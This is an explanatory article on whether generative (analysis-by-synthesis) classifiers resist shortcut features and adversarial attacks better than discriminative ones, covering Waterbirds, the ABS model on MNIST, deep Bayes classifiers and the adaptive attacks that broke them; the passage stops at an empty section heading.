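# Do analysis-by-synthesis classifiers resist shortcut features better than discriminative ones?

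## How a generative classifier works and why it might ignore shortcuts

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a species to a photograph or "toxic" or "harmless" to an online comment. Most neural-network classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn only the probability of each label given the input, written p(y|x). A generative classifier learns what the inputs of each class look like, written p(x|y), and picks the class that best accounts for the input. Statisticians were using simple versions in the 1930s. Interest returned once neural networks could generate convincing images and text. Researchers hoped that a classifier that models the whole input would be harder to fool and less likely to get the right answer for the wrong reason.

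### Core features and shortcut features

The standard example of a classifier being right for the wrong reason is one that recognises cows by the grass around them. Most cows that people photograph stand on grass, so a system that detects grass will label most cow pictures correctly. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 0.99 confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow".

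The same researchers measured the effect with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by an animal's movement or body heat. They trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19% of animals in new pictures from those locations and 41% in pictures from nine other locations in the region. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and about 20%, but the rate was still more than twice as high at the other locations. Background scenery was therefore only part of what the network had learned.

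*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Grass is a shortcut feature for "cow", while the animal's shape is a core feature because it defines the label and keeps predicting it when the scenery changes. In the paper's toy demonstration, a network learned to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network could have used shape or counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller, but it learned location and did no better than guessing when the shapes moved. The people who set the task intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the training images indicated this.

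The Waterbirds dataset tests the cow problem under controlled conditions. To make it, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy when the test images were weighted to match the training mix. When the test images were split into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%.

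### Classifying with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of classifier:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common class y is, and p(x) is how probable the input is when all classes are pooled. A discriminative classifier learns the left-hand side directly. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the likelihood of the input under each class, and uses it to compute the left-hand side. Since p(x) is the same for every class, it drops out of the comparison, and the classifier picks the y with the largest log p(x|y) + log p(y).

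A generative classifier seems to do more work than the task requires. Whether a photograph shows a waterbird is one bit of information, but a generative classifier has to model details such as feathers and ripples to estimate how probable the photograph is. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) described a near-consensus in favour of the discriminative approach and cited the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's advice never to solve a more general problem as a step towards solving a narrower one.

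Vision science offered a reason to classify images with generative models. In analysis by synthesis, recognising an image means finding the causes that could best regenerate it. In *Vision as Bayesian inference*, Yuille and Kersten (2006) describe a system that uses fast, discriminative cues to propose what might be in a picture, then uses generative models to check each proposal against the pixels. In their example, the cues detect a face in the bark of a tree, but the system drops the face because a model of trees accounts for the same patch better. They call this "explaining away". They also note that Bayesian inference does not strictly require analysis by synthesis, and that their system needs the proposals because checking every possible explanation of a complex image is impractical. A plain generative classifier can do without proposals because it tries every class on a fixed list,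 so its practicality depends on how much computation each class takes.

### Three stand-ins for the likelihood

Most modern generative image models do not output p(x|y) directly, so researchers use a score in its place. The choice of score largely determines how much compute the classifier needs.

**A variational autoencoder's lower bound.** A variational autoencoder consists of an encoder, which compresses an image x into a short list of numbers z called the latent code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. Training maximises a quantity that can never exceed the true log-likelihood:

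log p(x|y) ≥ E[log p(x|z, y)] − KL(q(z|x, y) ‖ p(z))

The expectation E averages over the codes that the encoder q produces for the image x. The term inside it measures how well the decoder reconstructs the image. Under the usual Gaussian assumption, this term is the negative of a scaled squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. The KL term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's codes move away from p(z), the model's prior distribution over codes. Without this penalty, a model of sevens might give a one a good score by using an unusual code that no real seven would need.

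Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, trained one autoencoder for each of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of small handwriting images. To classify an image, they tried 8,000 random codes in each autoencoder and improved the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent, for a total of 80,000 codes and 500 gradient steps per image. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, kept the encoder and averaged over ten sampled codes per class, which takes far less computation.

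**A diffusion model's denoising error.** A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To score a class, one mixes the image x with random noise ε at a random strength t, giving x_t = √ᾱ_t x + √(1−ᾱ_t) ε, where ᾱ_t sets how much of the image survives. The network, told to assume class y, then estimates the noise. The score is the average squared error of that estimate with a minus sign in front:

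score(x, y) = −E‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖²

A diffusion classifier picks the label that gives the smallest denoising error. The network should remove noise from a picture of a heron more accurately when it is given the label "heron" than when it is given the label "truck."

The error varies more with the noise sample than with the label, so it must be averaged over many samples. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (2023) used 250 evaluations per class for each image. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, trying every class this way takes 250,000 passes through a large network per image, while an ordinary classifier needs one. The compute required limited the ImageNet test to 10,000 images. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) call the compute such classifiers currently need "impractically high".

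**A language model's summed log-probabilities.** Text is the easy case. A language model predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Li, Kumar and Pathak replace the usual start-of-text marker with a special token that stands for the class, and train the model on labelled texts in that form. The log-likelihood of a text is then a plain sum:

log p(x|y) = Σ log p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}, y)

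One pass through the network computes the whole sum, so classification takes one pass per class, or two for toxic versus harmless. This score is also the model's exact likelihood. The autoencoder's bound and the denoising error are approximations, which can cause errors unrelated to shortcuts. If the autoencoder's bound is closer to the true likelihood for one class than for another, the comparison is biased toward that class. The denoising error is a reweighted version of such a bound, so its differences between classes do not convert directly into probabilities.

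### Why modelling the whole input might help

Generative classifiers might ignore shortcuts because of a difference in when learning stops. Geirhos and colleagues argue that cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the Waterbirds dataset, a classifier that uses only the background can label 95% of the training images correctly. As the network grows confident on those images, their loss flattens out and they no longer lead it to learn other features. Li, Kumar and Pathak saw the same pattern in the gradients of a text classifier. The remaining 5% still affect what the network learns, but there are few of them and a large network can memorise them. Results from Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. Their standard network labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land,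 but was only 60.0% accurate on new images from its worst group.

A generative model still has to learn the bird after it has learned the background. It is trained to assign high probability to the whole photograph, so it has to predict both the bird's pixels and the water's. A poor model of the bill lowers that probability even if the model predicts the background perfectly. Li, Kumar and Pathak therefore expect the model to learn the core features eventually, because the objective covers them. They also expect it to give most weight, when it classifies, to the features that agree most consistently with the label, which ought to be the core ones.

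Generative training may not be enough to make a classifier ignore shortcuts. A generative model learns the shortcut as thoroughly as the core feature, and in a photograph the background often fills more of the frame than the animal. Geirhos and colleagues warned that learning to generate data forces a network to model every variation in it, but does not by itself produce representations useful for other tasks, let alone good performance on shifted data. The label also accounts for only a tiny part of an image's log-likelihood, so a model can greatly improve its training score without getting better at telling the classes apart.

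### The answer both kinds share

With unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit it exactly, generative and discriminative classifiers make the same predictions. The discriminative classifier learns the true p(y|x) of the training distribution directly. The generative one learns the true p(x|y) and p(y), and Bayes' rule turns these into the same p(y|x). If grass makes "cow" more probable in the training distribution, beyond what the animal's visible shape already establishes, both classifiers will use grass, and they will be correct to do so for that distribution.

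Lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison compare naive Bayes, a generative classifier, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Naive Bayes assumes that the features of an input are independent of one another within each class. If that assumption holds, the two methods converge to the same classifier as the training set grows without limit. If it doesn't, logistic regression can adjust its weights to compensate and should perform better given enough data.

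Any advantage for generative classifiers must therefore come from non-ideal conditions, and one candidate is finite data. Ng and Jordan proved that, with enough data, logistic regression has an error at least as low as that of naive Bayes, but it may need a number of examples proportional to the number of features n to get close to that error. Under conditions they specify, naive Bayes gets close to its own final error with a number of examples proportional to log n. If the number of features doubles, logistic regression may need twice the data, while naive Bayes needs only a fixed amount more. In most of their experiments on 15 datasets, naive Bayes did better at first and logistic regression then caught up or overtook it. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, which probably had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up. These results show that the two training methods can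 produce different classifiers from the same limited sample, but they are not evidence about shortcuts, because they concern test data from the same source as the training data.

The advantage could also arise because many rules fit the training images of stars and moons, and training with the two objectives may favour different ones. Or it could come from inputs that the training distribution never produces, since no amount of training data constrains the shared ideal answer, p(y|x), on those inputs.

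### Two cues that disagree

A small calculation shows how much depends on the core feature. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and a classifier sees just two cues. The core cue, say the shape of the bill, points to the correct label 95% of the time. The shortcut, the background, does so 90% of the time. Within each class the two cues err independently. Now a picture arrives with a waterbird's bill and a land background:

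- if it is a waterbird, the bill is right and the background wrong, with probability 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095;
- if it is a landbird, the bill is wrong and the background right, with probability 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045.

The odds are 19 to 9 for waterbird, a probability of about 68%. The ideal classifier follows the core cue, but with much less confidence than if the background had agreed with it, which would have made the odds 171 to 1. If the bill is right only 85% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.085 for waterbird and 0.135 for landbird, or odds of 17 to 27, and the ideal classifier chooses landbird.

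| Reliability of core cue | Odds for the core cue when the cues disagree | Accuracy on training distribution | Accuracy if the background becomes random | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19 to 9 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 85% | 17 to 27 | 90% | 50% | 0% |

The switch is abrupt. In the lower row the ideal classifier always follows the background, so it mislabels every bird on the wrong background. A classifier that looked only at the bill would have stayed at 85% throughout, but it would have scored worse on the training distribution, so neither generative nor discriminative training would favor it. Li, Kumar and Pathak found a related reversal in simulated data with limited training examples. Their generative classifier beat the discriminative one when the core feature was precise, but lost to it on both ordinary and shifted data when the core feature was four times as noisy.

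The calculation also shows how a generative classifier can rely on a shortcut more than it should. Suppose the background enters as two measurements, the colour of the ground and its texture, which always agree. The second adds no information, so the correct odds in the 95% case are still 19 to 9 for the bill. Naive Bayes counts the background twice, multiplying 9 by 9, and gets odds of 19 to 81, which favour the background. Logistic regression can avoid this by learning to split the weight between the two measurements. Deep generative models do not assume independence so crudely, but a photograph has thousands of background pixels, and any mistake about how they depend on one another can skew the odds in the same way.

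### Three tests that measure different things

Researchers have tested whether generative classifiers are better than discriminative ones at handling natural distribution shift, detecting unfamiliar inputs, and resisting adversarial examples. A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others.

In natural distribution shift, as with the camera traps and Waterbirds, the inputs are real or realistic and the correct labels are the same as before, but some cue no longer predicts them. The measure of success is accuracy, either averaged over the shifted data or in the worst group.

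Detecting out-of-distribution inputs, those from a different source than the training data, requires p(x), the overall probability of the input. A discriminative classifier outputs probabilities that add up to one over the labels it knows, so it has to label even a meaningless image. Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that label an abstract pattern "guitar" with high certainty. A generative model can in principle assign an image a low probability under every class, but p(x) cancels when the classifier compares classes. An image that is extremely improbable as a seven, but ten thousand times more improbable as a one, is classified as a seven with near-total confidence. Schott and colleagues had to add a constant to every class's score to make their classifier return an even spread of probabilities on unrecognisable images. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reject inputs whose likelihood falls below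 a threshold, but acknowledge that existing generative models miss some outliers. Even a perfect detector would not help a classifier recognise a cow on a beach, because flagging a picture as unusual does not identify what is in it.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be nearly invisible and still switch a network's answer to almost any class the attacker chooses. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma explain why a generative classifier might resist these attacks. If adversarial examples lie far from the training data of the class they are mistaken for, their likelihood under that class should be low. That they lie far away is a conjecture, and the argument makes resistance to attacks depend on how well the model estimates likelihood.

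A classifier can resist attacks and still fail under natural shift, or the reverse. One that reads only the background could be very hard to attack, because small pixel changes can't make a lake look like a forest, yet it would misclassify every waterbird photographed on land. A classifier that has learned the bird's shape may make errors that ordinary photographs never trigger but a deliberate search quickly finds. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite earlier studies in which adversarial robustness did not carry over to distribution shift. Robustness to attack is also harder to measure than accuracy. As Schott and colleagues point out, each attack gives only an upper bound on the smallest change that would fool a model, so a defence that survives every known attack may still fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of how that defence works.

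## The analysis-by-synthesis model on MNIST

The first strong evidence that a generative classifier can resist adversarial attacks came from experiments on handwritten digits. In 2018 Schott and colleagues built a classifier called ABS, for "analysis by synthesis", and tested it against many kinds of attack, including one they designed specifically for it.

Ordinary networks already labelled about 99% of MNIST digits correctly, and many researchers thought the dataset too easy to be interesting. Schott and colleagues argued that nobody had solved it against adversarial attacks. They would count it as solved once a model reached 99% accuracy and could be fooled only by images that people might also read as either digit. The best defence at the time was a network that Madry and colleagues had built with adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the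 network to label them correctly. Schott and colleagues suspected that this network had learned to block one type of perturbation without learning much about digits.

### Searching for the best reconstruction

To score an image, ABS searches each digit's decoder for the best latent code instead of taking one from the encoder. An encoder is itself a neural network, and an attacker could fool it into returning a bad code, so Schott and colleagues used the encoders only in training. Each code has only eight numbers, which makes the search feasible. The score of digit y is

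s_y(x) = max over z of [ −KL(z) − ‖G_y(z) − x‖² / 2σ² ] + constant

where G_y(z) is the image that the decoder for y produces from code z, KL(z) is the penalty for unusual codes, and σ sets how heavily reconstruction error counts. ABS then turns the ten scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = (exp(α s_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α s_c) + η)

The offset η evens out the probabilities for unrecognisable images because it dominates when all ten exponentials are tiny. It hardly matters when one exponential is much larger than η. Schott and colleagues set η so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 0.9. Because η is the same for every digit, it affects the classifier's confidence but never which digit ranks first.

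They also tested Binary ABS, a version that rounds each pixel to black or white before scoring. This loses little information, since most MNIST pixels are already almost black or white. Binary ABS also multiplies each digit's score by a factor between 0.96 and 1.06, which the researchers tuned discriminatively to raise accuracy.

### Three measures of a perturbation

An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Researchers measure the size of an attacker's change in three ways. L0 is the number of pixels changed, by any amount. L2 is the square root of the summed squared changes, so turning one black pixel white gives an L2 of 1, and turning four white gives 2. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ bound of 0.3 lets an attacker change all 784 pixels by up to 0.3 each.

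These measures allow different attacks. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4, about the same as turning 70 black pixels white. A model can therefore withstand large L2 perturbations and still fail within a modest L∞ bound.

### A guaranteed minimum

The ABS score cannot jump when the image changes slightly, because its reconstruction term depends on the distance between the image and a reconstruction. If an attacker moves the image by an L2 distance of ε, its distance to any fixed reconstruction changes by at most ε.

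This gives a minimum size for a successful attack. Let r be the distance from the original image to its reconstruction by the correct decoder, and d the distance to the nearest picture that any wrong decoder can produce. After the attack, the old reconstruction is at most r + ε away and every wrong one is at least d − ε away. Leaving out the KL penalties, which the full bound includes, the label cannot change as long as

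r + ε < d − ε, or ε < (d − r) / 2.

The full bound averaged an L2 distance of 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS over the test set. An earlier method by Hein and Andriushchenko guaranteed 0.48. All three distances are small, since turning a single black pixel white changes the image by an L2 distance of 1.

The guarantee also assumes that ABS's search for d finds the closest picture a wrong decoder can produce. If the search misses a closer one, the true bound is lower. Schott and colleagues argue that the search generally comes very close to the minimum because the space of codes is smooth and has few dimensions. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that the search finds the minimum, so the bound is an estimate.

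### Results under attack

For each image and model, Schott and colleagues kept the smallest successful perturbation that any of their attacks found. The table gives the median size of these perturbations and, after the slash, the model's accuracy against perturbations within a fixed bound.

| Model | Accuracy without attack | L2 (bound 1.5) | L∞ (bound 0.3) | L0 (bound 12 pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
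| Plain network | 99.1% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% | 9 / 19% |
| Plain network, binarised input | 98.5% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% | 11 / 38% |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% | 10 / 34% |
| Madry et al. | 98.8% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% | 4 / 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% | 22 / 78% |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% | 36 / 82% |

ABS is clearly the most robust model in L2. The median distance needed to fool it is 2.3, equivalent to turning about five black pixels white, compared with about two pixels for the Madry network. In L0, both versions of ABS are much more robust than the other models. The Madry network is the weakest in L0, where changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half the images, fewer than for a network with no defence.

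The accuracy of ABS drops to 8% within the L∞ bound of 0.3. This happens because its score sums reconstruction error over all pixels, so many small changes can outweigh the difference between two digits.

Binary ABS reaches 77%, but rounding the pixels probably accounts for most of the gain. A black pixel raised to 0.3 rounds back to black, which undoes the attack before the image reaches the generative model. Binarising the input raises even the plain network's score from 0% to 64%. According to *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), the Madry network also appears to get its robustness by thresholding pixels at about 0.5. Rounding makes L2 attacks easier, because an attacker can flip a black pixel by raising it to 0.5 instead of 1, which halves the distance.

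The Madry network's 88% accuracy also depends on the perturbation bound. Madry and colleagues trained the network against perturbations of up to 0.3, and Schott and colleagues note that a bound of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS. At 0.4, Binary ABS is 60% accurate and the Madry network is 7% accurate.

Schott and colleagues claim state-of-the-art robustness on all three measures, but no single model achieved it. ABS leads on L2, and Binary ABS leads on L0 and on the median L∞ perturbation. The best evidence that the generative part matters comes from L2 and L0, where rounding alone does little for a plain network. Many of the altered digits that fool ABS would also make a person hesitate between the old label and the new one, while those that fool the plain network look almost unchanged.

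### Noise images and human judgements

Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it until a model assigned a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. The plain network and the Madry network both assigned such probabilities to images that no person would recognise as a digit, but ABS did not. The offset alone does not explain this difference, because adding one to ordinary networks did not improve them.

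In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) ran a more demanding version of this test. They took nine MNIST models, including ABS, and adjusted noise images until two of them confidently disagreed, for example with one detecting a 7 and the other a 3. At least one model must be wrong, and human observers can judge which. This avoids the usual assumption that a small perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

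Images on which two discriminative models disagreed mostly looked meaningless to people, but when a discriminative model disagreed with ABS, the image almost always showed a recognisable digit, the one ABS had detected. Golan and colleagues showed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary test digits to 30 people, who rated how likely each image was to contain each digit. Across the whole set, ABS's outputs correlated best with the ratings.

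ABS differs from the other networks in ways besides being generative, so the researchers tested some other explanations for its advantage. ABS uses a separate network for each digit, but giving a discriminative model the same structure did not make that model more human-like. A classifier built on features from a large network trained on natural photographs did not outperform ABS. ABS also kept its advantage when the images started as real digits instead of noise.

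ABS still fell well short of fully explaining human judgement. The average rating of the other participants predicted each person's ratings better than any model did. On the ordinary test digits, ABS predicted the ratings less well than the discriminative models. A very simple generative model, which compares images pixel by pixel with the training examples of each digit, came second overall. Its high ranking suggests that part of the generative models' success is due to MNIST, where digits of the same class overlap closely in pixel space.

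### Attacks that recover the missing gradients

Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the classifier fail. ABS has no simple gradient because a search lies between the image and the score. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. Their concern was reasonable, since several defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference turned out to work only by hiding their gradients, and attackers circumvented them soon after acceptance (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). An adaptive attack also later defeated an autoencoder classifier related to ABS, by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma.

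Schott and colleagues tried to compensate with attacks that need only the model's predictions, attacks that estimate gradients numerically, and a custom "latent descent" attack that moves the image step by step towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class's decoder. Estimated gradients are imprecise, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) treats ABS's published accuracies under attack as upper bounds.

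Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, approximated the missing gradient. Their attack runs the search to the end, takes a few steps back from the solution, and runs those steps forward again. This short sequence is easy to differentiate, and its derivative shows how the best code shifts when the image changes. On a version of ABS with eight-number codes, the attack needed an average L2 distance of 4.85, compared with 6.16 for latent descent.

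These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 2.3. Chen and colleagues scaled pixels from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance, so their figures correspond to about 2.4 and 3.1 on the earlier scale. They also retrained the model and tested it only on telling 3s from 5s. The fairest comparison is between the two attacks, and the new one needed 21% less distortion. Part of that reduction was probably already in the 2018 results, since the other attacks had lowered the median for ABS from 2.7 under latent descent to 2.3. The original robustness figure was probably somewhat too high, but Chen and colleagues still rated ABS as comparable to adversarial training.

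Their other finding is more troubling for generative classifiers in general. Increasing the code from 8 numbers to 32 reduced the distortion needed from 4.85 to 3.90. With the larger code, the autoencoder for 3s could also reconstruct 5s, so a good reconstruction no longer indicated the class. Chen and colleagues attribute this to "holes" in the space of codes, regions where the decoder produces images unlike its training data. Restricting the search to common codes did not noticeably help. A better image generator can therefore be a worse classifier, which is a problem for extending ABS to images that need a powerful generator.

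### Changes that people notice and the model ignores

A classifier can also be too stable. If someone redraws part of a 3 so that it becomes a 5, the label should change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues built such images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). For each test digit, they searched for a similar training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. They then copied onto the original only the differences needed to change which digit people saw. Forty people labelled the results. For 55 of 100 images from the L0 attack, at least 70% of the image's labellers agreed on a new digit.

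The table compares the usual test, where the digit and its correct label stay the same, with the new one, which includes only images that changed the digit people saw.

| Test | Plain network | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit unchanged, L0 up to 25 pixels: correct | 0% | 43% | 63% |
| Digit changed, L0: agrees with people | 80% | 58% | 47% |
| Digit unchanged, L∞ up to 0.4: correct | 0% | 0% | 60% |
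| Digit changed, L∞ up to 0.4: agrees with people | 51% | 18% | 8% |

The models' ranking reverses between the two tests. Binary ABS keeps the original label on 60% of images under ordinary attacks of size 0.4, but it agrees with people on only 8% of images changed within the same bound that people read as a new digit. The L0 changes that succeeded in changing the digit people saw altered a median of 25 pixels, while the median L0 attack on Binary ABS needed 36. Some of the model's reported robustness is therefore to changes large enough that the correct answer may have changed too.

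Tramèr and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which training or designing a model to ignore all changes below a certain size also makes it ignore the ones that matter. The explanation suits Binary ABS better than ABS, which had no L∞ robustness at 0.4 to lose and still agreed with people on only 18% of the images. The L∞ percentages also rest on a few dozen images at most. Even so, they limit what one can conclude from Golan and colleagues' finding that ABS matched people best on images built to make models disagree, because ABS matched people worse than a plain network did on small edits that turned one digit into another.

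### Stripes, fog and zigzags

Mu and Gilmer tested ABS on accidental changes, which neither kind of adversarial test covers. They applied 15 corruptions to the MNIST test set, including blur, noise, fog and stray lines, at strengths that left the digits readable. ABS averaged 82.5% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for a plain network and between 78.9% and 81.1% for three adversarially trained networks.

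ABS was more accurate than the plain network on several corruptions. It scored 96.2% against 91.8% when a zigzag crossed the digit, and 97.1% against 95.2% when noise altered scattered pixels. On brightened images it reached 98.1%, while the adversarially trained networks fell to between 10% and 45%. But inverting the pixels in a vertical stripe down the middle cut ABS's accuracy to 24.4%, against 91.5% for the plain network, and fog cut it to 52.1%, against 91.7%.

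A likely reason is that ABS has to account for every pixel, including those unrelated to the digit. No decoder has learned to draw a stripe, so the stripe adds a large error to all ten scores, and the model may choose whichever digit has ink where the stripe is. A discriminative network can learn to give such pixels little weight. Modelling the whole input helped ABS with thin strokes and scattered noise, but here it made the classifier depend on irrelevant parts of the image.

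### Beyond digits

ABS is slow because it searches every decoder, and each additional class needs another autoencoder and another search. In a preliminary trial by Schott and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, ABS reached 54% accuracy on a task that standard networks had nearly solved. They suggested using better and faster generative models, though the later finding about flexible autoencoders complicates this. *Generative Models as a Robust Alternative for Image Classification*, a thesis from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the same problem, that generators can reconstruct images outside their training distribution, and adds that complex images need a better measure of similarity.

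When Golan and colleagues repeated their human comparison on CIFAR-10, they replaced ABS with a hybrid model that combines generative and discriminative training. The hybrid predicted people's judgements best overall, but on the controversial images alone it was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks. The simple pixel-comparison model, which had ranked second on MNIST, came last.

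## Deep Bayes classifiers and the attack that broke them

In 2018 Li, Bradshaw and Sharma introduced deep Bayes, a method for building generative classifiers. It was faster than ABS because it used an encoder instead of a search, and they applied it to small colour photographs as well as digits. In most of their tests it resisted attack much better than comparable discriminative networks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated its most robust version. One of the attackers, Wieland Brendel, had helped create ABS.

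### The off-manifold conjecture

Very few possible arrangements of pixels look like a digit or a photograph. Researchers picture the realistic ones as a thin surface, or manifold, inside the space of all images. According to the off-manifold conjecture, adversarial examples lie off this surface. A discriminative network never has to learn where the surface is, so training does little to constrain its outputs for images just off the surface. Li and colleagues relied on this conjecture. A generative classifier in effect measures how close an image lies to the surface for each class, so it should detect an image that lies off the surface.

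There was already evidence against the conjecture. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, a task in which the manifold is known exactly. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a search confined to the spheres still found some. On the inner sphere, which has radius 1, points were on average only 0.18 from the nearest mistake. The researchers also proved that on this task any model, including a generative classifier, that misclassifies even a small fixed share of points has mistakes close to most points.

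Results on images are mixed. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reports that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, but that a deliberate search can find others on or close to it. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022), approximate on-manifold attacks succeeded more often than off-manifold ones. The conjecture seems to fit the examples that standard attacks usually produce better than those an attacker could find.

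### Two ways to connect image, label and code

A deep Bayes model links an image x, a label y and a latent code z. Li and colleagues compared seven ways of linking them, four generative and three discriminative. In one generative structure, which they say ABS shares, the label comes first and the decoder sees both label and code:

p(x, z, y) = p(y) p(z|y) p(x|z, y)

In another, which they call GBZ, the code comes first. One network predicts the label from the code, and another decodes the image from the code alone:

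p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)

GBZ was the most robust in most of their tests. It is a generative model, since it assigns a probability to every image, but dividing by p(x) gives a familiar-looking rule for choosing the label:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|z) p(z|x) dz

GBZ works out which codes could have produced the image, predicts a label from each, and averages the predictions. DBX, a discriminative model in the comparison, uses the same formula. DBX learns p(z|x), the probability of each code given the image, only to predict labels, while GBZ derives it from a model of how codes produce images. Both models make the final decision with a network that predicts labels from codes.

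### Three detectors

Li and colleagues added three detectors that reject suspicious inputs. The marginal detector rejects an image if its overall probability p(x) is too low. The logit detector applies the same test to p(x, y) for the label that the classifier chose, so it can reject an image that is plausible in general but implausible for that label. The KL detector compares the classifier's output probabilities with the average output for training images of the chosen class, and rejects the image if the two differ too much. Because it needs only output probabilities, it also works with a discriminative classifier. The researchers set each threshold to reject 5% of unaltered training images.

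Some earlier defences screened or cleaned the input with a separate generative model, which could miss the changes that fooled the classifier. Deep Bayes uses the same generative model to classify images and detect attacks, so Li and colleagues expected an image that fooled the classifier to have a low probability under that model.

### Results under standard attacks

The first tests used MNIST and a two-class set of aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. On unattacked images, the generative models were about as accurate as the discriminative ones on MNIST, but they scored 89% to 92% on aeroplanes and frogs, compared with 95% to 97% for the discriminative models. The table gives accuracy under two standard attacks, PGD and MIM. Both repeatedly adjust the image along the classifier's gradient within an L∞ bound, and MIM adds momentum to the steps.

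| Classifier | MNIST, bound 0.3: PGD | MNIST, bound 0.3: MIM | Aeroplanes and frogs, bound 0.1: PGD | Aeroplanes and frogs, bound 0.1: MIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBZ | 32.5% | 5.6% | 67.4% | 40.4% |
| Other three generative models | 6–8% or 9% | 2–9% | 22–26% | 15–17% |
| DBX | 6.0% | 19.7% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Other discriminative models | 0–1% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

Every generative model beat every discriminative one at telling aeroplanes from frogs. The MNIST result is weaker than it first appears, because under whichever attack did more damage, the generative model GBZ was 5.6% accurate and the discriminative model DBX 6.0%. At the smaller bound of 0.2, GBZ still led, with 27.4% accuracy to DBX's 18.3%.

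The detectors showed the opposite pattern. The logit detector caught at least 98% of successful MIM attacks on MNIST at 0.3, but between 11% and 25% on aeroplanes and frogs at 0.1. Li and colleagues suggested that squared pixel error, which their models used to judge reconstructions, is a poor measure of similarity for natural images.

Li and colleagues report results for two fully generative models on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and both scored below 50% even without an attack. They therefore built generative classifiers of features instead of pixels, taking the features from a middle layer of VGG16, an image network already trained discriminatively to 93.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The combined system had high accuracy on ordinary images and seemed much more robust than VGG16 alone. Under PGD at a bound of 0.02, GBZ was 38.3% accurate and VGG16 was 0.6% accurate. At 0.05, GBZ was still 24.2%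 accurate, and the KL detector caught 97.7% of the successful attacks.

They also designed an adaptive attack against both the classifier and the detector. On MNIST at a bound of 0.2, they first accounted for the model's random sampling, which cut GBZ's accuracy from 57.4% to 35.5%, but the logit detector caught 90.7% of the successful attacks. When they put the most weight on evading the detector, it caught only 11.5%, but GBZ's accuracy rose to 90.5%. They concluded that this attacker could not beat both parts at once. The results could equally be explained by the attack being bad at finding images that met its two competing goals.

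### One term decided the label

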